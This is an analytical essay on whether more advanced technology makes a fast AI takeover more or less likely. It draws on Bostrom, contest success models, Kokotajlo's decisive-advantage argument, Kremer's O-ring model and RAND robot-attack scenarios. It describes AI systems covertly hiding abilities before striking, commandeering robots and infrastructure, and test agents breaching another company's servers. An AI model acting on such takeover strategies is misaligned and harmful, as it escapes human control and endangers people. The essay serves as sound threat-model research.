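# Whether a fast AI takeover becomes more likely as a society grows more technologically advanced

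## What the question asks

An AI system trying to take over the world would have to use the technology that existed at the time, and the people and machines resisting it would use it too. The question is whether more advanced technology makes a fast takeover more or less likely.

The answer bears on when it would be safest for very capable AI to arrive. If advanced technology helps the attacker, that is a reason to prefer that such AI arrive early, before other technology improves, whereas if it helps the defenders, that is a reason to wait. Most of the vocabulary for discussing this comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Several of his terms sound alike and need sorting out first.

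### Takeover and takeoff

An AI takeover is an event in which one or more AI systems acting together gain lasting control over humanity against its wishes. The takeover is fast if they gain control within months of the first serious attempt. A program that shuts down a power grid for a week has not taken over, because its control does not last. Software that a government allows to make decisions because voters like the results has not taken over either, because people have accepted its control. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI reached the internet and spent days breaking into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. That was a grave security failure, but such an intrusion is an attempted takeover only if the agents are aiming for lasting control over people.

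Takeovers can also be slow. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a wide range of ways in which humanity might lose control, from a single system that cooperates at first and then suddenly turns on its makers to people gradually ceding control as AI systems replace them in economic, political and social roles. Gradual loss of control may have no first attempt from which to measure how long it takes. It surely depends on technology too, since people can only hand over jobs that machines are able to do, but technology could affect it quite differently from a sudden seizure.

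Takeoff is the rise of AI from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers often conflate takeoff with takeover. The glossary of the discussion site LessWrong, for example, defines a takeoff as ending with a system "capable enough to control the fate of civilization". Yet either can happen without the other. A company could train a system that became superhuman within a week and still did as it was told. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, argues that a human-level system able to spread copies of itself over the internet might take control of human infrastructure with no explosive growth in ability. A reader's comment beneath *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on takeoff, imagines a stock-trading program without general intelligence whose investments are arranged so that switching it off would ruin a wide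 range of powerful financial institutions. Both scenarios depend heavily on the surrounding technology, since no program could do either in a world without networks or automated markets.

### Two clocks

Bostrom measures takeoff from when a machine reaches the human baseline to when it reaches strong superintelligence. He defines the human baseline as the intellectual capability of a representative adult who has the information sources and technological aids available in developed countries. Strong superintelligence is a level vastly above the combined intellectual capability of humanity. Between these two points, the system may pass the crossover, after which its further improvement comes mainly from its own work.

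He fixes both human yardsticks at about their 2014 levels. That is sensible for measuring how fast a machine grows, but it is awkward for the present question because people in a more advanced society would have better instruments and software than people had in 2014. A system could therefore pass the 2014 mark and still be behind the people around it.

He then divides takeoffs by how long they last, and ties each speed to what people could still do about it.

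| Takeoff | Duration | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Fall back on preparations already in place |
| Moderate | Months or years | Use existing institutions and systems, with too little time to build new ones |
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Test different policies in sequence, train experts, negotiate treaties |

The boundaries between these categories are loose. Bostrom's scheme doesn't cover takeoffs lasting weeks, but his next chapter counts them as fast. On LessWrong, a "hard" takeoff takes minutes, days or months and a "soft" one takes years or decades, so a rise lasting eight months is moderate by Bostrom's definition and hard by LessWrong's. The textbook of CeSIA, a French AI-safety organisation, puts fast takeoff at days or even hours but describes slow takeoff by its economic effects, with output perhaps growing 10 to 30 percent a year,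 several times today's rate, before growth speeds up further.

The starting point also varies between sources. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines human-level AI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. No single adult can do that, so this starting point comes later than Bostrom's.

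What sets the speed of a takeoff, on Bostrom's account, is a ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. After the crossover, when most of the effort comes from the system itself, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one, so growth accelerates unless recalcitrance rises fast enough to cancel the gain. Bostrom concludes that a takeoff, if one happens, will probably be explosive. *Superintelligence 6* breaks this reasoning into ten steps and finds it unconvincing. The most disputed step is the assumption that strong progress before the crossover either becomes explosive by itself or brings the crossover close.

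Whoever is right about that, the ratio describes how quickly a system grows. It has no term for opposition, but a takeover also depends on what everyone else does in the meantime.

So a takeover must be timed separately, from the first hostile move to lasting control. Bostrom's illustrative scenario shows why the starting point matters. After its takeoff, the system prepares covertly, and may hide its abilities, get access to networks and raise money. It acts openly only when it no longer needs secrecy. If the hidden phase lasts two years and the open phase an afternoon, the takeover is slow when measured from the first hidden step but extremely fast when measured from the open strike. The earlier starting point is better for comparing levels of technology, because defenders (the people, institutions and AI systems that would resist) can act during the preparation if they notice it, and whether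 they notice depends partly on their technology.

### Decisive advantage and lasting control

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, in technology or other things, that is large enough to permit complete world domination. He uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. A singleton could be a dominant AI, a tyranny, a democracy, or even a set of global norms with effective means of enforcing them. A successful AI takeover would normally produce a singleton, but many kinds of singleton would not involve AI.

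Bostrom treats having a decisive advantage and using it as separate questions. Tomasik notes that the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 but did not use it to destroy the Soviet Union. The parallel is imperfect because a few early atomic bombs may not have been enough to dominate the world, but it shows that a large military lead can go unused.

Writers also differ on who holds the advantage. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine" in which the first actor to build superintelligence, typically a state, gains a decisive advantage over its rivals. That view assumes the builders stay in control of it. In an AI takeover, they do not stay in control, and the system holds the advantage over everyone, including its builders.

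In either case, the advantage is one agent's position relative to the others, while technological level describes a whole society. Better technology across the society might widen the gap between the strongest agent and the rest, narrow it, or leave it unchanged.

### What "more technologically advanced" can mean

A society's technological level is what its tools and knowledge allow it to do at a given time. This covers at least three things, which need not rise together or have the same effect on the chance of a fast AI takeover.

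One is better general technology, such as energy, biotechnology and weapons. Take a society that can design, make and distribute a new vaccine within days. An AI system that planned to hold such a society to ransom with an engineered virus would have a much weaker threat, so here the advance makes a fast takeover less likely. (The same laboratories might also make the virus easier to produce, and the sign of the effect then depends on which side gains more.)

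Another kind of advance is in the machinery that an AI can run on or operate, such as computers, networks and robots. If factories, warehouses and ports all used robots that take instructions over a network, an AI that broke into the network could control the robots at all of them and would need little help from people. This advance makes a fast takeover more likely, at least if security has not improved too.

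The remaining sense of "more technologically advanced" is that other parties have more capable AI. If banks, armies and power companies already run AI systems that watch for intruders, a new AI with hostile aims has rivals that think as quickly as it does. That should make a fast takeover less likely, as long as those systems keep serving the people who run them. Tomasik expects something similar, with many narrower AI systems already in use before the first fully human-level one appears.

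A society that is ahead in one of these respects would probably be ahead in the others, but they are separate quantities. It could have excellent medicine but few robots, or many robots but only one company with capable AI.

Technological level also differs from how quickly that level rises. Two societies might have the same machines on the day an AI attempts a takeover, though one acquired them over fifty years and the other over five. The slower society has had longer to find the weaknesses in its machines and write rules for their use. Since both societies are at the same level, any difference in how they fare comes from the rate of progress.

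An invention can also exist for a long time before a society makes much use of it. Sarma and colleagues treat technical capability, practical deployment and the transformation of society as separate targets for forecasting, and the gaps between them can be very large. In a 2023 survey of experts that they cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which requires the economy to put such machines to work, was 2116. The gap is partly due to the wording of the questions. Still, if a takeover were attempted between those dates, little of the large amount of defensive technology already invented would be in use.

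### Attempt and success

The probability of a fast takeover is a product of two others:

P(fast takeover) = P(attempt) × P(quick success, given an attempt)

Technological progress could move the chance of a takeover attempt and the chance that an attempt quickly succeeds in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a less advanced society the chance of an attempt is 10 percent and the chance that it quickly succeeds is 20 percent. The chance of a fast takeover is then 2 percent. In a more advanced society, where many more AI systems are running, suppose the chance of an attempt is 40 percent and the chance of quick success is 10 percent. The chance of a fast takeover doubles to 4 percent, even though each attempt is half as likely to succeed quickly.

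Repeated attempts widen the difference. If a hundred independent attempts each have a 1 percent chance of quick success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Real attempts would not be independent, since people would presumably change their defences after the first failure. The two probabilities also affect each other. A system able to estimate its own chances might hold back while defenders were strong, in which case the attempts that did occur would tend to be the ones more likely to succeed.

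The question here is mainly about quick success given an attempt. Whether an AI system would try at all depends largely on what goals its training has given it, and Bostrom too sets motive aside while he works out what a hostile system could do. Four arguments connect that chance of quick success with the technological level of the society in which the attempt takes place:

- Advanced tools magnify the advantage of a more capable agent, so an AI system that is better than its opponents at using tools gains more from a world that is full of them.
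- Other agents are better equipped too, so the same system faces defenders with stronger means of detecting and resisting it.
- A new system has more existing technology to master in an advanced society before it can match, let alone overpower, the people who already use that technology.
- A more advanced society has probably had longer to study AI and its dangers, so it knows the risks better and is readier to act on them.

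## What the comparison holds fixed

Each of the four arguments compares an attempted takeover in a less advanced society with one in a more advanced society, so each has to hold something about the AI system fixed. One option is its absolute capability, so that the same program makes its attempt in 2026 or in 2066. Another is its strength relative to the defenders, so that it is, say, twice as strong as they are in either year. A third is its lead in time, so that in either year it has what everyone else will have three years later. These choices lead to different answers, so two people can disagree about whether advanced technology favours the attacker simply because they are holding different things constant.

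### A formula for the chance of winning

Economists who study conflict use contest success functions, which are formulas that turn the strengths of two opponents into each one's chance of winning. Much of the early work concerned rent-seeking, in which firms spend money competing for favours from a government, but the same formulas apply to lawsuits, elections and wars. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two families of them. The older one is the ratio form:

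p = Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Bᵐ)

Here A is the AI's strength, B is the defenders' strength and p is the AI's chance of winning. The exponent m sets how decisive an advantage is. The formula is equivalent to odds of (A/B)ᵐ to 1 in the AI's favour. If the AI is twice as strong as the defenders (A = 2, B = 1) and m is 1, its odds are 2 to 1, a chance of 0.67. If m is 4, the odds are 16 to 1 and the chance is 0.94. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, describe m as a measure of how much luck matters. When m is near zero, the two sides have nearly equal chances whatever their strengths, and when m is very large, the stronger side almost always wins.

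Strength in these formulas means everything a side brings to the fight. For an AI system, that includes its own skill and the tools it can use, and the tools may be the smaller part. Jia and Skaperdas review a statistical analysis by Rotte and Schmidt of battles fought since 1600. Better leadership raised an attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points and better morale by about 27, while the estimated effect of better technology was slightly negative and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The historians who scored the armies knew who had won, which may have biased their ratings of the generals, and armies that met in battle probably tended to have similar weapons. Even so, it would be a mistake to judge a side's strength by its equipment alone.

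### The same AI against better-equipped defenders

Suppose the AI's strength stays at 2 while better technology raises the defenders' strength from 1 to 4. With m at 1, the AI's chance of winning falls from 0.67 to 0.33. With m at 4, it falls from 0.94 to 0.06. Advanced technology makes a fast takeover less likely here whatever the value of m, because only the defenders have improved.

An AI's strength can change while its capability stays the same. A program that is good at breaking into computers could stop the trains in a country where computers run the railways, but it can do nothing in a country without computers. If the program used every new tool as well as the defenders did, A and B would rise in proportion and its chance of taking over might not fall. The conclusion that defenders gain therefore also assumes that the AI benefits less than they do from the technology around it. That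 may well be true if the AI has to learn to use equipment that the defenders have used for years, but it may be false if a program can operate most of the new technology directly.

This comparison would fit a world in which a treaty stopped AI research for twenty years while work on vaccines, batteries and network security continued. When the treaty ended, the same AI system would face a better-equipped world. Without such a treaty, the comparison is rather artificial, because AI developers use better chips and software as soon as they can get them. A program from 2026 that attempted a takeover in 2046 would be twenty years out of date, and a newer system would more likely make the first serious attempt.

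### The same ratio of strength

A newer system would have the tools of its own time, and so would its opponents. The simplest way to represent this is to multiply both strengths by the same number. If the AI's strength, A, rises from 2 to 20 and the defenders' strength, B, rises from 1 to 10, the ratio form gives the same chances as before, 0.67 with m at 1 and 0.94 with m at 4, because the two increases cancel.

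Hirshleifer's alternative is the difference form, in which the chance depends on how many units of strength separate the two sides:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(B − A))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. With A = 2 and B = 1, the AI's chance is 0.73. Multiplying both strengths by ten, as before, widens the gap from 1 to 10 and raises the chance to over 0.999. Jia and Skaperdas explain that, in general, multiplying both strengths by the same number leaves the chance unchanged in the ratio form, while adding the same number to both leaves it unchanged in the difference form.

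| Strength of AI and defenders | Ratio form, m = 1 | Ratio form, m = 4 | Difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| 20 and 10 (both multiplied by ten) | 0.67 | 0.94 | over 0.999 |
| 12 and 11 (ten added to both) | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 2 and 4 (only the defenders improve) | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to fit fights under nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that stay effective throughout. He expects the difference form to fit fights where the losers have refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. He reasons from the case of a side that commits nothing, which loses everything in the ratio form if its opponent commits anything, but keeps some chance in the difference form, about 0.27 against an opponent of strength 1. Nations that surrender usually keep something,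 because finding and carrying off everything of value takes the victor a lot of effort.

A struggle for control of the world looks more like the second kind of fight. People could hold out in remote places, an AI could leave copies of itself on unchecked servers, and neither side would know the other's strength very well. These conditions seem to favour the difference form, and therefore the jump from 0.73 to over 0.999.

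However, the jump depends on the units of strength. Hirshleifer's full formula multiplies the difference in strength by a constant, k. In the table k is 1, but its value matters a great deal here.

If weapons became ten times better while k became ten times smaller, because one more rifle matters less once there are tanks, the AI's chance would stay at 0.73. With k fixed, the multiplication also removes the refuges that made the difference form attractive, since a side that commits nothing now has a chance of about 0.00005. Better weapons do not by themselves remove hiding places that quickly. Anyone who relies on the difference form has to explain why k would stay the same as technology improved.

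Jia and Skaperdas point out that the ratio form is the difference form applied to the logarithms of the two strengths. The choice between them therefore depends on whether what matters is how many units stronger one side is or how many times stronger. Data on battles have not settled this. The main data set for the Second World War records only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, so nobody can use it to estimate the difference form. The economist Sung-Ha Hwang built a formula that has both forms as limiting cases and, as Jia and Skaperdas report, concluded that the ratio form fitted the wars of seventeenth-century Europe. That is some evidence for the ratio form, though those wars were very different from a conflict involving AI systems.

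If the ratio form is roughly right, better tools that multiply both sides' strength equally don't change either side's chance of winning. But better tools might also raise m, as more accurate weapons and better sensors could do by leaving less to chance. *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000) treats this "decisiveness parameter" as a crucial determinant of who wins, and *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) argues that a world of independent rivals with no authority above them can last only while m is fairly low. A higher m favours the stronger side, though, and an AI making its first attempt may be the weaker one. If its strength is 1 and the defenders' is 2, raising m from 1 to 4 cuts its chance of winning from 0.33 to 0.06.

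One side might also use the same tools better than the other. If new technology makes the AI ten times stronger and the defenders only five times stronger, their strengths go from 2 and 1 to 20 and 5, and when m is 1 the AI's chance rises from 0.67 to 0.80. If the defenders instead gain tenfold and the AI fivefold, the AI's chance falls to 0.50.

Finally, absolute strength might matter as well as relative strength, either through the difference form or because a contest can end in stalemate. Jia and Skaperdas describe a formula by Blavatskyy that allows for a draw. In a simple version, the AI's chance of winning is p = A / (1 + A + B). With strengths of 2 and 1, the AI wins with a chance of 0.50, the defenders win with a chance of 0.25, and the chance of a draw is 0.25. With strengths of 20 and 10, these chances are 0.65, 0.32 and 0.03. The ratio of strengths is the same, but each side is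 more likely to win because both have grown stronger while the obstacles to any victory have not grown. This matters for a fast takeover because an AI that only reaches a draw has not gained control.

### The same lead in years

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a single project or AI system could come to dominate the world even if AI improves gradually. People who expect gradual improvement often conclude the opposite, reasoning that a leading system's rivals would never be far behind. Kokotajlo accepted for the sake of argument the prediction of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI system would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage, whether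 or not it used it.

His argument starts from Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to compare players. Elo is a contest success function in which every 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 percent of the time. In the ratio form, a 400-point lead corresponds to being ten times as strong if m is 1, but only about 1.8 times as strong if m is 4.

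Kokotajlo rates nations on their ability to make war. He puts Germany in 1939 about 400 points above Poland, and the Axis powers in 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which would give them roughly a 15 percent chance of winning. If all of 1939 Germany had been moved back to 1910, he thinks it would have stood about 400 points above the entire world at that time. More generally, he claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have taken over the world of thirty years earlier.

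The ratings are guesses, and Kokotajlo says he is no historian, so his argument depends mostly on his examples. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived, and those ships were obsolete about a decade later. By "obsolete" he means roughly that a single new ship could defeat the entire combined fleet of the old type. He writes that in a dogfight between aircraft built thirty years apart, only the supply of ammunition would limit the newer ones. He adds that any great power of 1910 could have conquered Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in its way.

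From this he concludes that a 30-year lead would have been enough during the Industrial Revolution. The equivalent lead is 3 years if progress is 10 times faster, and less than four months if it is 100 times faster.

### From obsolete fleets to control of the world

Whether the naval example is realistic depends on what makes the new ship better. *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare* (Vandenbroucke, 2023) uses a model of combat that Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, in which a force's effectiveness is the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. Numbers matter so much because extra ships do more damage and also leave the enemy with fewer ships to shoot back. By this rule, one new ship facing fifty old ones has to be 2,500 times as good as each of them to match them. A ship that only sails faster or aims better would not come close. But if the old guns cannot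 pierce its armour, the old ships do almost no damage, and it can keep sinking them until its ammunition runs out.

A side that wins a battle this way could still lose the war. Vandenbroucke models the Pacific War as a long war of attrition in which each side's factories replace its losses, so the result depends on production as well as on the weapons each side has at the start. Germany in 1939 relied on imported fuel and raw materials. Moved to 1910, it would have had to get them from a world whose industry was thirty years behind its own. Its tanks might have run out of fuel before it won, though it might also have captured the oilfields before that happened.

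Winning a war may not bring lasting control either. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, many of the heavy weapons there dated from the Soviet war that ended in 1989. The invaders drove the Taliban from power within months, but the Taliban retook the country in 2021. Kokotajlo's point about the great powers is better evidence than his examples of ships and aircraft, because those powers ruled much of the world for generations. But they were several rival states, and none of them had to subdue, everywhere at once, opponents who had modern weapons.

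Nuclear weapons make the naval comparison a still poorer guide to the present. Pimpale's blog post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes that an advantage is decisive only if its holder can and will stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. An attacker facing a nuclear power must also prevent retaliation, or make sure that retaliation does it no harm that matters. A thirty-year-old warhead can still destroy a city, whereas a warship from 1850 was little use thirty years later. The threat of retaliation might deter an AI system with no population to protect less than it would deter a government, although the system would still need electricity and computers.

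Size is also a problem, because Kokotajlo's thirty years come from comparing the strongest nations with the rest of the world, while an AI project starts out as a small part of one nation's economy. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he did not think the same of a company. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a company gaining control of the United States government rather than fighting it. The company would do this through lobbying, activism and perhaps some skulduggery, probably after its own AI systems had taken control of it. That could happen, but obsolete fleets are no evidence for it, because a thirty-year advantage in gunnery shows very little about how large an advantage in persuasion would be enough.

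### Rate of progress and level of technology

Kokotajlo's conversion from thirty years to three is correct if strength grows exponentially and its doubling time shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. If strength doubles every ten years, a thirty-year lead is worth three doublings, so the leader is eight times as strong as its rivals. In the ratio form with m at 1, its chance of winning is then 0.89, close to the 90 percent in his comparison. If progress is ten times faster, strength doubles every year, and a three-year lead gives the same eightfold advantage. If progress is a hundred times faster, a lead of 0.3 years is enough.

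The level of technology, however, doesn't affect this calculation. If two societies both double their strength every ten years, a thirty-year lead gives an eightfold advantage in both, even if one society is a thousand times as powerful as the other. Faster progress makes a given lead more dangerous. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore about the rate of progress, and it supports a claim about more advanced societies only if they also progress faster.

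Kokotajlo thinks that a thirty-year lead was probably not enough for a takeover during most of human history but became enough with the Industrial Revolution. He takes this as evidence that the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, but one contrast between two eras cannot show that the relation is proportional. In the comments on his review, he wrote that data showing the necessary lead shrinking in step with faster progress would be a striking confirmation. In the review, he also withdraws his earlier argument that a project could easily keep such a lead, because he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time. He still holds that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough.

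Strength may also grow by a fixed amount each year instead of doubling at regular intervals. Suppose it grows by one unit a year and the AI is ten years ahead. When the AI's strength is 20 and the defenders' is 10, the AI's chance in the ratio form with m at 1 is 0.67. Ninety years later the strengths are 110 and 100, and its chance is 0.52. The lead is still ten years, but it helps much less because ten years of progress is now a smaller share of each side's strength. With this kind of growth, a fast takeover by an AI with a fixed lead in years becomes less likely as technology advances. In a very advanced society where progress had stopped altogether, a thirty-year lead would give no advantage.

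## Better tools in the hands of a more capable agent

If new technology makes both sides stronger in the same proportion, the ratio form gives the AI the same chance of winning as before. The argument that advanced technology favours the AI is that the proportions would differ, because an agent that is better at using tools gains more when better tools arrive. This comparison keeps the gap in skill between the AI and the people resisting it fixed, and raises the level of the technology that both can use. The argument has three premises:

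1. Advanced tools reward skill more than simple tools do.
2. The AI can get access to these tools.
3. They let the AI act on the physical world quickly and without human help.

Any of these could be true without the others. An AI could be better than any chemist at planning experiments but have no access to a laboratory. It could also control every machine in a laboratory and still depend on people to deliver the chemicals.

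### Long chains of steps

A model from development economics gives a reason to believe the premise about skill. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because NASA launched it at a temperature at which one kind of component, the O-rings, malfunctioned. In the model, making a product takes n steps, and a mistake in any one of them can ruin it. A worker's skill, q, is the fraction of the product's value that survives, on average, after the worker has done a step. In the simplest case, the worker either does the step perfectly, with probability q, or makes the product worthless. If every step has the same q and mistakes are independent of each other, then:

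P(success) = qⁿ

Suppose one agent gets 99% of steps right and another gets 95%. They are hard to tell apart on a single step, but the difference grows with the number of steps in a task.

| Steps | Chance of success, q = 0.99 | Chance of success, q = 0.95 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.006 | 62 |
| 500 | 0.007 | almost 0 | about 900 million |

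If simple technology involves chains of 10 steps and advanced technology involves chains of 100, the more skilled agent is 1.5 times as likely as the less skilled one to succeed with simple technology, and 62 times as likely with advanced technology. Extra workers don't close the gap, because Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within a chain, just as a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

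Long chains also hurt the more skilled agent. At 100 steps it fails almost two times out of three, and at 500 steps it fails more than 99 times out of 100. The difference between the two agents' chances of success is largest at about 40 steps and then shrinks, because both chances approach zero. Whether the ratio or the difference matters more depends on the consequences of failure. A factory can throw away its failed products, so making 62 times as many good ones is a large advantage. An AI attempting a takeover may have only one try before people switch it off. If its plan has 100 steps, its chance of success is 0.37, and the fact that a less careful attacker would have almost no chance is little help to it.

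An agent can also choose how complex a project to take on. In Kremer's model, more complex technology is worth more per step when everything goes right, although each additional step adds less than the one before. If B(n) is this value per step and B′(n) is the rate at which it rises with n, the best number of steps satisfies

−ln q = B′(n) / B(n)

For example, if B(n) is the square root of n, the best choice is about 50 steps for the agent with a q of 0.99 and about 10 for the agent with a q of 0.95. Both then succeed about 61 percent of the time, so the more careful agent can take on a project five times as complex at the same risk. But if the society's most complex technology has only ten steps, the more careful agent has to stop at ten, and much of its skill goes unused. Technological progress would help a highly skilled AI by giving it projects difficult enough to need its skill.

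Some evidence for this comes from whole economies. Kremer points out that rich countries specialise in complicated products such as aircraft, while poor countries make simpler ones such as textiles. He also cites the economist Christopher Clague, who found that poor countries are relatively less efficient in industries that use many different inputs. The model predicts both patterns if workers in rich countries make fewer mistakes. But poor countries also have less reliable electricity and transport, which would hurt complicated industries most. Kremer accepts that each pattern may have several causes.

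He also cites Gregory Clark's study of cotton mills in the early twentieth century. One worker in New England did as much work as 1.5 British workers, 2.3 German workers or nearly 6 Greek, Japanese, Indian or Chinese workers, although the mills used the same equipment. So some workers can get much more out of the same tools than others. However, all the mills were at one level of technology, so the study doesn't show whether the differences would have been smaller with spinning wheels or larger with computers.

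### Tools that forgive mistakes

The number of steps in Kremer's model is the number of chances to make a mistake that spoils the whole product. It is not the number of parts in a machine, and dividing a job more finely doesn't increase it. Kremer's example is a waiter, whose work gives the same result whether it is counted as one task with a q of 0.97 or as three tasks (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the money) with a q of about 0.99 each.

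This matters because engineers often put the difficult steps inside the machine. A phone contains billions of transistors, but a child can use it to take a photograph. Taking one in 1860 meant coating a glass plate with chemicals, exposing it while it was still wet and developing it within minutes. Photography is far more advanced now, and the photographer has far fewer steps to get right. If most technology develops like this, progress reduces the advantage of a skilled user.

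Many advanced tools also let their users correct mistakes. Suppose both agents notice whenever a step fails and can repeat it once. The chance of getting a step right rises from 0.95 to 0.9975 for the less skilled agent and from 0.99 to 0.9999 for the more skilled one. Their chances of completing all 100 steps become 0.78 and 0.99, so the more skilled agent is only 1.3 times as likely to succeed, down from 62 times without retries. Backups, automatic tests and "undo" buttons work roughly this way.

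An AI acting in secret might not get second chances, since a failed break-in can alert the people it is trying to deceive. The long-chain figures would then fit its situation better than the figures with retries, and its best plan would have few steps.

The calculations so far also assume that an agent is equally good at everything. In Kremer's example, halving the quality of work in just two steps, such as maintaining machines and keeping accounts, cuts output by 75 percent, however good the rest of the work is. An AI that is right 99 percent of the time on 98 steps, but only half the time on two steps that require manual skill, has a 9 percent chance of completing all 100, compared with 37 percent if it were equally reliable on every step. Today's AI systems are much better at writing software than at handling objects, so they may be far from benefiting fully from machines they understand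 very well.

### Do AI assistants widen the skill gap?

Studies of people who use AI assistants give more direct evidence on whether a new tool helps skilled users more than unskilled ones. The economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company that gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare staff who had it with staff who were still waiting. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that the assistant raised the number of issues staff resolved per hour by about 14 percent, and that less experienced and less skilled workers gained the most. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of the literature on AI in product management, adds that the study covered 5,179 people and that the tool did not significantly help the most skilled. Judging by the text of their conversations, weaker workers seemed to have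 begun communicating more like strong ones.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found the opposite pattern. They gave a randomly chosen subset of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to an AI business assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and tracked revenues and profits for five months. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well gained just over 15 percent, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to which advice the entrepreneurs followed and how they put it into practice.

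The results are compatible because the jobs were different. Many customers call with problems that somebody has already solved, so an assistant can pass on what the best workers do. But nobody has already worked out whether a particular shop should lower its prices or start selling cakes, and an owner who chooses badly among ten plausible suggestions can end up worse off than with none. So a tool narrows the skill gap when it supplies good judgement, but widens it when users need good judgement to use it well.

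Nobody has taken over the world before, so an AI attempting it would have no record of good practice to copy. This makes the task more like running a business than answering support calls, which favours the premise about skill. But much of the work of stopping an AI is routine, such as installing security updates or verifying the identity of anyone who asks for access. An AI assistant could bring ordinary staff close to the level of the best at these jobs, which would favour the defenders.

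A tool can also hinder its most skilled users. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba in which an AI tool improved customer-service staff's interactions with customers but not how well they resolved problems. It also disrupted the top performers' work. They may have needed more time to adapt, and an AI system might adapt faster.

All of these users were human, and the gaps in skill between them were modest compared with the gap people imagine between a superintelligent AI and everybody else. The studies show that advanced tools don't always favour the more skilled user, but they can't show how large the effect would be for an AI.

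### Getting access to the machines

The premise about access has become easier to believe as people have connected more equipment to networks. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, treats self-driving cars, drones, and household and business robots as bodies that an AI could use. Millions of these machines are already in operation. Many robots of one type run the same software, so an attacker who finds one flaw might gain control of all of them. The paper warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an enemy.

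One of its scenarios is set at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones deliver explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while other driverless vehicles block the highways and locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack disrupts a third of the country's container-shipping capacity. If robots have taken over most repair work by then, too few people may know how to fix the damage.

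RAND has also run exercises in which an AI controls robots, drones, and the systems that manage water and power supplies. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report that participants thought a successful response would depend on preparation before the crisis. They wanted the ability to analyse AI and cyber incidents quickly, infrastructure that could better withstand an attack, and a detailed plan.

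These exercises are useful for finding weaknesses, but their designers gave the AI control of the machines, which could be difficult to get in practice. A remote AI can't use even a very advanced factory robot if the robot accepts instructions only from its built-in panel. It could more easily take over a much simpler pump with an internet connection and a weak password.

Access therefore depends on how people connect and secure machines as well as on how advanced the machines are. Vermeer and colleagues recommend that manufacturers build robots for particular jobs, and that governments set minimum security standards and ban especially dangerous combinations of mobility, dexterity and onboard computing. A society that did all this could have many robots and still offer little of use to an attacker. The researchers acknowledge that such restrictions would be expensive, because the versatility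 that makes a general-purpose robot dangerous also makes it useful. Competing companies and countries will be tempted to skip the restrictions.

### An AI that still needs people

An AI system runs on chips that wear out, in buildings that need electricity and cooling. People operate the power stations, mine the metals, make the replacement chips and repair the chipmaking machines. An AI that killed these people, or drove them to stop working, would soon stop running. A quick and violent takeover therefore depends most on the premise that the AI can act without human help.

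A RAND project on human extinction reached the same problem from another direction. Michael Vermeer describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He, an engineer and a mathematician left aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. They looked at three methods:

- **Nuclear weapons** would probably fail. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, people are too numerous and too spread out, and some would survive the fallout and the nuclear winter.
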